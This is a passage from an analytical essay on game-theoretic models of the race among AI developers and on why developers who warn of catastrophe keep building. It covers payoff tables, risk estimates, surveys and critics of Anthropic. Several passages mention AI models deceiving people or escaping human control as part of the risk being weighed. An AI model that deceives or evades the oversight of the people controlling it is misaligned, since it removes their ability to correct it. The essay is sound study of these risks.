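Each firm's expected result is 24 with two firms and a 20% risk, 5 with three firms and a 25% risk, and −6.5 with four firms and a 30% risk. In the four-firm case, all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one firm dropped out and the other three kept racing, it would still face a 25% risk of catastrophe, with no chance of the prize. Its expected result would be −20, a larger loss than if it had stayed in. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris, firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

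The critical number in this example lies between three and four, but a larger prize or a smaller danger would raise it, so counting the real frontier developers cannot show whether the industry has passed it. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it reduces the risk of catastrophe only below the critical number, where firms spend enough of the extra money on safety. Above that number, it increases the risk.

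The economists are fairly optimistic about commitments. If one firm can convince the others that it will move more slowly and spend more on safety, they slow down too, and all of them can benefit. A promise that its maker can rewrite at any time, as Anthropic could, is unlikely to convince them. Firms may also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety. In this model, a company can therefore consistently spend billions on a race while asking the government to restrain it.

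### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

It seems natural that a sufficiently terrible risk would eventually stop a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not, if the disaster would hit everyone equally. The model has two players, which Tan compares to the United States and China, though the reasoning also applies to companies. Each decides whether to deploy AGI before the other does. AGI is worth V to the winner, deploying it costs I, it turns out safe with probability π, and otherwise both players suffer a loss of D. If the winner takes everything, the expected results are:

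- for the player that deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the player that comes second, −(1 − π)D

The loss from a disaster, D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them, and deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π. But the first player expects to come out ahead only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

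If deploying lowers a player's payoff by 10, a disaster lowers each player's by 500, and the chance of a safe outcome is 80%, the suicide region covers AGI values from 12.5 to 137.5. At a value of 100, the first to deploy can expect −30 and the other −100. Doubling the loss from a disaster enlarges the region, raising the top to 262.5 and leaving the bottom at 12.5.

A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium. Suppose it believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 70%. If a disaster means a loss of 500, going first reduces its expected loss by 0.1 × 500 = 50. With these numbers, it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. The players most worried about disaster may therefore be the most eager to go first. A model cannot show whether AI developers actually think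 this way.

Tan's result depends on comparing going first with coming second, which leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. In the example, both players would then get 0, which is much better than −30. The disaster cancels out of this comparison only for a player that is sure its rival will deploy if it does not. Tan says the model describes a race already under way, unlike one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide beforehand whether to race. In their model, cooperation becomes stable once the expected loss from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

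The suicide region would also disappear if the second-place player received enough of the prize. By Tan's formula, that player would need about 48% in the example above. Alternatively, a player that deploys unsafely could forfeit a deposit, but the deposit would have to be 2D to fully correct the player's incentives. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller deposit would still help.

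### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Much of the disagreement is about which of two standard games the AI race resembles, and a small example can produce both. Two firms each choose to go fast or slow. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing. Each firm loses D if there is a disaster. The risk of disaster is 10% if both go slow, 25% if one goes fast and 30% if both do. A firm that goes fast alone wins 90% of the time, and firms moving at the same pace have equal chances. If both go slow, for instance, each firm has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and then an even chance of the prize, so it expects 0.90 × 50 − 0.10 × D.

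| What the firm and its rival do | Firm's expected result | If D = 100 | If D = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slow | 0.90 × 50 − 0.10 × D | 35 | 15 |
| Firm goes fast, rival slow | 0.75 × 90 − 0.25 × D | 42.5 | −7.5 |
| Firm goes slow, rival fast | 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × D | −17.5 | −67.5 |
| Both go fast | 0.70 × 50 − 0.30 × D | 5 | −55 |

When a disaster costs 100, each firm does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 42.5 instead of 35 if the rival goes slow, and 5 instead of −17.5 if the rival goes fast. Both firms therefore go fast and get 5 each, although they would have got 35 each by going slow. Agreeing to go slow is not enough to solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each firm would gain by breaking the agreement.

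When a disaster costs 300, going fast is still the better response to a fast rival, since it yields −55 instead of −67.5. But the better response to a slow rival is now to go slow, which yields 15 instead of −7.5. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. If both firms are going slow, or both are going fast, neither gains by changing speed alone. A firm should go slow if it thinks there is at least a 36% chance that its rival will. If a disaster cost 200, it would need to be 70% sure.

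The prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game when D, the severity of a disaster, reaches 150. Above 550, going slow is the better choice whatever the rival does. Between about 117 and 150, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma and also expect a net loss from the race, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Going fast is hard to give up because joining a race adds less danger than starting one. The first firm to speed up raises the risk by 15 percentage points, and the second adds only 5. If the second added nothing, as in Tan's model, no disaster would be bad enough to make a firm go slow against a fast rival.

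Both games are collective-action problems, because both firms would prefer going slow together to going fast together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drawing on work by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, says companies end up spending less on safety than they would like while keeping roughly the same places in the race. Cooperation becomes easier when firms trust each other more, gain less by cheating, or lose less by being cheated. For example, if a firm going fast alone won only 70% of the time instead of 90%, the firms would be in an assurance game even with D at 100.

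The firms would have no collective-action problem if they preferred racing together to slowing down together. The example leaves out losses from delay, such as revenue that arrives later. If slowing down together made each firm lose more than 30 in this way, both would rather race together when D is 100. Game theorists call this situation deadlock. A firm in a deadlock might still blame its rivals for its speed, but it would oppose a rule that slowed everyone equally.

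### The objection that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to the common claim that rivals would each build superintelligent AI whatever the others did. In its basic model, if nobody builds the AI, nothing happens. If somebody does, it causes a disaster with probability p. When the other side holds back, building alone is worse than holding back as long as

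p > W / (W + D)

where W is how good it would be to win and D how bad a disaster would be. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to make the race an assurance game. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The essay points out that Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, have both given probabilities of at least 10%. By their own estimates, then, they may well be in a race that they would prefer to leave if others did.

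The result depends heavily on whose losses count. For somebody who cares about all of humanity, a disaster could easily be 99 times as bad as winning is good. A company's shareholders, as shareholders, can lose no more than the value of their shares. If that is about as much as they hope to win, the race remains a prisoner's dilemma until the risk of disaster reaches 50%. Executives also stand to gain fame, wealth and perhaps medical advances that would lengthen their own lives. So the same company could be in either game, depending on whether it acts for its shareholders or for everyone.

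Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the essay quotes as a defender of racing, is skeptical of treaties for a different reason. He argues that states would fear that falling even months behind could become permanent, and that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy. His argument is compatible with an assurance game, in which two sides that both prefer mutual restraint will still race if neither can be confident of detecting a breach in time.

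### Seeing and trusting rivals

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes his answer, "I think so", and Amodei's, "I would prefer that." Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers describe an assurance game, in which each firm would prefer to stop if the others did too. The paper examines what such firms would need to know about each other to stop.

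In one model, two firms develop a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances, and a firm that stops cannot start again. If the danger is low compared with the profits, each firm continues whatever the other does. If the danger is high, each wants to stop only if the other stops. When firms can see each other's decisions immediately, the race always ends by a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too.

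Each firm would like to be the second to stop, so delays in learning what the other is doing make stopping harder. If the delay is long enough, both may keep going until disaster is certain. When each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be the kind that never stops, they also race until disaster in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm would want to change alone). With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust they are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can even be harmful when trust is moderate, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

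Real developers can slow down and speed up again, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow for this. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible rate of AI development. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's AI has moved ahead of what is safe. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves, and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. What the firms do depends on how the danger of racing compares with two values:

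- Below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot keep up a joint slowdown that starts at the safe limit.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to the safe pace together.
- Above (1 − g)α, keeping to the safe pace is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times no longer is.

The middle range has a width of (1 − g)β, so it is wider when a firm loses more from its rival's improvement. That loss is a good measure of how competitive the market is. Almost everywhere in this range, both firms would prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one of the economists' examples, racing immediately is only about 1.5% better for the leading firm than staying at the safe limit until its rival catches up and then racing.

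A firm can discourage its rival from speeding up by threatening to race from then on in response. The threat works even in a prisoner's dilemma if the game goes on for long enough. In the two-firm example with D at 100, a firm that speeds up gets 42.5 instead of 35, but only until its rival responds, after which both get 5. If firms can improve their models in secret, a firm that speeds up keeps its advantage for longer. Fudenberg and Koh find that at moderate levels of danger, firms can keep to the safe pace only if the delay between building a model internally and releasing it is short enough. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest here, because if a few months of undetected progress led to permanent dominance, nobody could retaliate.

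A model that allows both racing and slowing down under the same conditions cannot explain why one happened rather than the other. If the industry is in this middle range, its speed depends both on how fierce the competition is and on what each developer expects the others to do. Public promises and private conversations could then change that speed even if profits stayed the same.

### Is racing against the racers' own interest?

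In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and a co-author reject the idea that major powers should speed up AI development out of self-interest. They agree that this view makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, but think it assumes the wrong payoffs. They think racing increases the risk of catastrophe far more than its supporters admit, partly by raising the danger of nuclear conflict and leaving technical safety research too little time to be effective. They also doubt that the winner would completely dominate the losers. They argue that a country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race too, and that international cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, could provide most of the same benefits with much less risk.

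In the two-firm example, suppose that the loser gets 20 and the winner 80, instead of 0 and 100. With D at 100, going fast against a slow rival now yields 30.5, while going slow still yields 35. This change is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But going slow is still not the better choice against a rival that is already going fast, so a firm or country that expects others to race would need a way to change their minds before it could safely slow down.

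Dung and his co-author write mainly about states, which can negotiate treaties and threaten each other. A company has fewer options. It cannot decide whether the United States and China will race, and cooperating with its competitors may break competition law. Even if Dung and his co-author are right about everyone's real interests, competition could still explain the developers' behavior. Companies act on what they believe they will gain, so one that overestimates the gain will race as eagerly as one that estimates it correctly.

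### How much of the speed could competition explain?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify how competition affects developers' speed and the risk of catastrophe. In its model, three developers each decide what share of their computing power to spend on improving their AI. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish when they have AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. The earlier a developer finishes, the better its chance of leading the market, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys all three. In the main scenario, the racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a single rule set the pace for all three in their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%.

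Gan works out how much safer a month of delay would have to make the world before a developer accepted it. For a racing developer, the required reduction in cumulative risk is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, r is how much they discount the future each month, κ is how strongly an early finish improves the odds of winning, and π (unlike Tan's π) is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With the scenario's numbers, this comes to about 8.3% a month. Developers acting together would require only r, or 0.25%. The figures differ because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, since the other two bear the rest, and because each hopes to take the prize from the others.

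Removing the contest for the prize would close 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if it were done first, but only 39% if it were done after making each developer count all the danger it adds. The order matters because the two causes, the contest and the danger developers don't count, strengthen each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the starting probability of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%.

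The 65% figure depends on Gan's assumptions, so it doesn't measure how much competition contributes to the actual pace of AI improvement. Gan assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research and chose a value of κ that produced this result. The timing and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The model also leaves out revenue from customers along the way, so it cannot compare competition with pressure from investors. Gan calls the figures illustrative, and they are more useful for comparing changes within the scenario than for judging the real industry.

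One such comparison suggests that one company's example has limited effect. If one developer slows to the jointly preferred pace, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they devote to research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule would achieve. Rivals might even speed up in response to a small slowdown, unless the prize is large enough compared with what each company would be worth without it. The prize must be more than three times that value with three developers, and more than eight times with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' more hopeful result about commitments may therefore depend on the size of the prize.

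Better safety research can also make developers go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if nobody changed pace. But the developers respond by raising the share of their computing power spent on AI research from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. This could explain why a company that sincerely invests in safety also speeds up. By the same reasoning, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, however, faster progress on safety makes a joint slowdown easier to keep up, because the safe pace rises with safety knowledge and firms have less to gain by exceeding it.

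### What could test the models

All these models assume that being first is valuable. In Gan's scenario, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5. Data on customers' spending could show whether this is realistic. If customers switch whenever a better AI model appears, an early lead brings no lasting advantage. A developer that fell behind would still lose revenue quickly, which would give it a reason to keep up with rivals but a weaker reason to get far ahead of them.

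The models of competition also assume that safety work takes time or resources that a developer could otherwise use to move faster. The evidence from Anthropic is mixed, since its safeguards against biological weapons took many teams a lot of work but did not visibly delay its AI models. Companies' internal records would allow a better test. If competition makes developers do less safety work, the records should show that they spend less time testing a model when they expect a rival to release one soon, even after allowing for differences in how dangerous the models are. The records should also show that developers use a smaller share of their computing power for safety when a new competitor catches up.

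Developers' reactions to a rival's slowdown are hard to interpret. Anthropic's pause on new releases is too recent to show much about the others. If they carry on at full speed, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in an assurance game where they don't trust Anthropic to keep its pause going, or in a deadlock where they never wanted to slow down. A slowdown that covered all developers, and that they could all verify, would distinguish these cases. Developers in an assurance game would keep to it voluntarily. Those in a prisoner's dilemma would support it but need penalties to stop them cheating, and those in a deadlock would try to prevent it.

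Developers' estimates of how likely and how bad a disaster would be are the hardest quantities to observe. In the two-firm example, these estimates determine whether a firm gains by going fast, but outsiders have to infer them largely from what executives say. An executive who privately thinks the danger is small can race without being forced to by competitors, and still use competition as an excuse.

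## Do developers believe that going ahead is safer than stopping?

An executive who points to competitors may be making an excuse, or may have a real plan for making AI safer. A developer could sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and that its own participation would reduce the danger. That belief would give it a reason both to make safety pledges and to build quickly. People who argue this way rely on some mix of four beliefs: that developers can manage the risk, that someone less careful would build the technology anyway, that safety research needs the most capable models, and that delay would cause deaths or give authoritarian states the lead.

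### The risk is manageable

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta, puts the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at effectively zero. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts it at 99%, as Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* LeCun's view would justify building at any speed, but it cannot explain why companies that warn of extinction keep building, because their leaders think the risk is much higher. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has mentioned a risk of roughly 10–25%, as have Amodei and Musk. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". His estimate appears in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate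 Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Amodei reconciles such numbers with building AI by arguing that developers can change the risk. In his November 2026 essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that whether criminals can use a model to make a weapon depends on its safeguards, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. On this view, an estimate of 10–25% is partly a prediction about how carefully people will behave.

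In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and says Amodei "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, so the dispute is about much more capable ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He thinks it would therefore probably require an international agreement (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If he is right, no company can make the risk small on its own.

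A few prominent people would not see humanity's replacement as a disaster, so they do not need to believe that the risk is manageable. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be "so bad" if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. They also recount an argument in which Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life.

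### Someone less careful would build it anyway

Anthropic has called its strategy a "calculated bet". According to a passage quoted by Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, the company says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Musk has made a similar argument with less emphasis on safety. In June 2025 he said he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realized it would happen with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

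If AI is coming regardless, Musk's participation may do little harm, but that doesn't mean it does any good. Anthropic, unlike Musk, also has to believe that its presence makes the outcome better. Musk added that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it, which is a reason for taking part that has nothing to do with safety.

Both versions assume that nobody can stop the race. Hassabis and Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace, doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). David Krueger, an AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, thinks such doubts are the executives' main mistake. He told Canadian legislators, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the executives' fear is real and that they want the race defused but generally do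 not believe it can be. He thinks governments could defuse it by restricting the huge quantities of computer chips and energy that developers need. If he is right, a company that wants to reduce the danger should put much of its effort into pushing for such restrictions.

### Safety research needs the most capable models

Amodei used to oppose slowing down partly because he saw no good use for the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying the dangers of advanced AI with them would have been like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. On this view, somebody has to build more capable models before researchers can learn how to make them safe.

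The argument becomes weaker as models improve. Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability. At least for him, the belief that once counted against a slowdown now supports one. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough, even if AI does much of the research.

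Safety researchers also need access to capable models more than they need their employer to lead. A company slightly behind the leader would have models that are almost as informative to study. Anthropic can therefore use this belief to justify staying near the frontier more easily than pushing it forward.

### Delay costs lives or helps authoritarian states

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that failing to build it would either deprive humanity of these benefits or place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

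A delay could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, but those deaths have to be compared with the risk of extinction. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if a year's delay caused all of those deaths, which is an extreme assumption, it would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Somebody who believes that the risk is at least 10%, and that a year or two of careful work would greatly reduce it, should therefore accept the delay. The calculation counts only people alive today. It also holds only if the delay makes everyone safer, so a company that expects its rivals to carry on could still reject the argument.

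Patients could also get some of the benefits sooner without faster progress in AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei noted that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He wants regulators to approve good drugs faster, and is more worried that regulation will slow medicine down than that it will miss important dangers in medicine.

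He worries that AI could be the ultimate tool of autocracy. A fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and AI could work out intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available information. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, it is unclear why the United States would still control it.

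### What researchers think the risk is

The best-known survey of researchers is from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 of them. The group asked how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers.

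Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of the survey, including the complaint that speculation about extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does through discrimination and loss of privacy. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four ways, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from one unusual wording, but it doesn't show that researchers know how to estimate such a risk.

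Estimates still vary widely with the wording of the question and who is asked. As of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, and attributed about 3 percentage points of that to AI. That question has a deadline and leaves out disempowerment. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, attendees gave a median of about 50% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. They had chosen to attend, so they were probably already more worried than most people.

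Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about these concepts may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about them.

Some newer surveys cover more immediate dangers or how to respond to them. Respondents in a July 2026 study gave a 20% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, within five years (International Business Times 2026, *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks*). In another survey, more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In a third, 14 of 25 researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk (*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* 2026), but 25 people are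 too few to represent the field.

The executives' estimates of 10–25% are higher than the typical researcher's in 2023, although not everyone was answering the same question. Other people inside the companies sometimes give similar figures. In September 2026 a leading Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also thinks the chance of extinction is at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Developers do not seem to think the danger is unusually small, so to justify going ahead on safety grounds they need to believe that it would be larger without them.

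### When does a careful newcomer reduce the risk?

Suppose that if the existing developers build powerful AI, there is a 20% risk of disaster. A more careful company is thinking of joining them. If it gets there first, the risk will be only 10%, and it has a one-third chance of getting there first. If its arrival changes nothing else, the total risk becomes

1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 20% = 16.7%

The newcomer lowers the total risk from 20% to 16.7%, but it also adds to the competition, and it may attract more investment or publish ideas that its rivals can use. If this raises every company's risk by a quarter, to 12.5% for the newcomer and 25% for the others, the total is 20.8%, slightly worse than if the newcomer had stayed out. An increase of a fifth would bring the total back to 20%.

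In general, the risk after the company joins is

(1 + k) × (q × c + (1 − q) × r)

where r is the others' risk, c is the newcomer's, q is its chance of being first, and k is the proportional increase in everyone's risk. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| What happens | Total risk |
|---|---|
| The careful company stays out | 20% |
| It joins and speeds nobody up | 16.7% |
| It joins and raises everyone's risk by a quarter | 20.8% |
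| It raises everyone's risk by a quarter, and was less careful than it thought (15% instead of 10%) | 22.9% |
| It raises everyone's risk by a quarter, but rivals copy its safety practices (15% instead of 20%) | 16.7% |

The last row is close to Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which a careful and successful company leads its rivals to adopt better safety practices. He says this does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and may copy its practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says that almost every time, after a few recruits did this, the other companies became much more interested in the practice.

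If this works well enough, the company does not need to win. Suppose it has no chance of being first but persuades its rivals to reduce their risk from 20% to 15%. It would then make the world safer as long as it raised everyone's risk by less than a third. Amodei says the race to the top works better for the leading company but works to some extent for others, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best practices are far from adequate.

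Like Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the calculation assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the newcomer's AI instead adds a separate 10% risk, and the others' risk stays at 20%, the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. The others would have to reduce their risk to about 11% to bring the total back to 20%.

A company that should never have joined the race could still be right to stay in it. In the case where the newcomer has raised the total risk to 20.8%, quitting would raise it to 25% if its rivals kept to the faster pace, which carries a 25% risk. This makes it hard to persuade a developer to leave by pointing to its past mistakes, but it also means that the developer's belief in its own usefulness is little evidence that founding it was a good idea.

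### Motivated reasoning and selection

Nobody can observe what the industry would have been like without Anthropic. By late 2025, twelve companies had safety frameworks like the one Anthropic published first, which could be a sign of a race to the top. But most of them had also promised governments at Seoul to write one. Amodei's recruits are weak evidence too. Mowshowitz points out that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters. The harm from extra competition is just as hard to measure, since investors and rivals might have moved quickly anyway.

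With so little evidence to correct them, people can easily come to believe what suits them. A founder who wants to run an AI company, for example, has a motive to conclude that the world needs another careful one. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many executives have ordinary overconfidence, like a contractor who has never built a bridge but promises that the first one will probably go well. They also think that the field has grown used to extreme risks. Engineers generally aim for a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 that a bridge will suffer a serious structural failure in fifty years. A 10% risk is ten thousand times as high, and the possible loss from AI is far greater.

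Selection could also explain developers' optimism, even if they all reasoned honestly. If a hundred people consider the arguments and only the five most optimistic start AI companies, the industry's leaders will be too optimistic on average. Yudkowsky and Soares write that some people already worried in 2015 that making superintelligent AI safe would be very difficult, and that OpenAI's founders were not among them.

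Worried people may also leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, saying that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune 2026). Each such resignation leaves the remaining staff slightly more comfortable with the strategy, on average. But many worried people stay. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of a real risk that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

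The executives' high estimates also suggest that the companies tend to attract people who think the danger is large and that they are the right people to handle it, rather than people who think AI is safe. A survey could look for this confidence by asking respondents how much their own company changes the probability of extinction, and whether they would expect a rival with the same policies to change it by the same amount. Asking only for the probability itself would not reveal it.

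### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, written by critics of the company. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, but has weakened its pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

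More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Soares, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI. The range of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but they could not all agree on what the company should do instead.

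Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and it says that it is speeding up its research with AI. The charge that it is also deceiving people is harder to check. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (Constantin 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). Such a company would be sincere in its claims about safety. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute takes a more cynical view, calling Anthropic's safety image a "veneer" that it used for marketing.

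Twelve days after the statement, Amodei gave his account of why Anthropic exists. He had worked on AI's risks since 2016 and had wondered whether to work in the field. He decided that a company could reduce total risk by developing better safety methods, making its rivals match its practices, and informing the public. He said that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

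Amodei gave three reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe differently, he wrote, "we would stop". This condition is much vaguer than the one in Anthropic's old pause commitment, which depended on particular abilities and safeguards. The new condition depends entirely on what the company believes, so the people whose judgement the critics distrust would decide whether it had been met.

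Amodei's promise to stop is also hard to reconcile with the argument that someone else would build AI anyway. Suppose Anthropic concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but still expected China or another company to try. Stopping would keep Anthropic from causing a disaster itself, but would not keep others from causing one. The promise means little unless Amodei would stop even then, which would imply he thinks there are some things a company should not do even if others will. Lifland does not think the world should wait until that point. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to it.

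### Belief or interest?

The timing of the warnings suggests that they are mostly sincere. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, another essay by Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that researchers with no company to promote had said similar things years before. But Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that even then, some executives raised tens of millions of dollars by repeating the warnings to donors who were more worried than the executives were. Old quotations can also misrepresent people's current views. The collection by AI Impacts includes one in which Bengio calls existential threats from AI unrealistic, although he later became one of the best-known people warning about them.

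Some of developers' reasons for going ahead look more like justifications they found later. Yudkowsky and Soares say that OpenAI's founders did not originally argue that China would otherwise build AI first. They add that anyone who really feared both a Chinese victory and a race would at least suggest a treaty. That criticism, written in 2025, no longer applies to Amodei, who called for coordination with China in September 2026. It is still fair to raise it with executives who mention China only when asked why they are building AI.

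Musk's record fits self-interest better than a consistent belief about safety. He once argued against making new tools for killing people, but in February 2026 ArcaMax carried a report that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing in a secretive Pentagon contest to develop autonomous drone swarms.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, cites former employees who say that the company's severance agreements contained secret clauses forbidding them to criticize it, and that it backed down only after the public condemned OpenAI for doing the same. A company that wanted outsiders to find its safety failures would have no reason to silence those most likely to know about them. But Anthropic held back its new models in November 2026, which a company interested only in revenue would be unlikely to do without outside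 pressure. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders cannot always tell when it had no choice.

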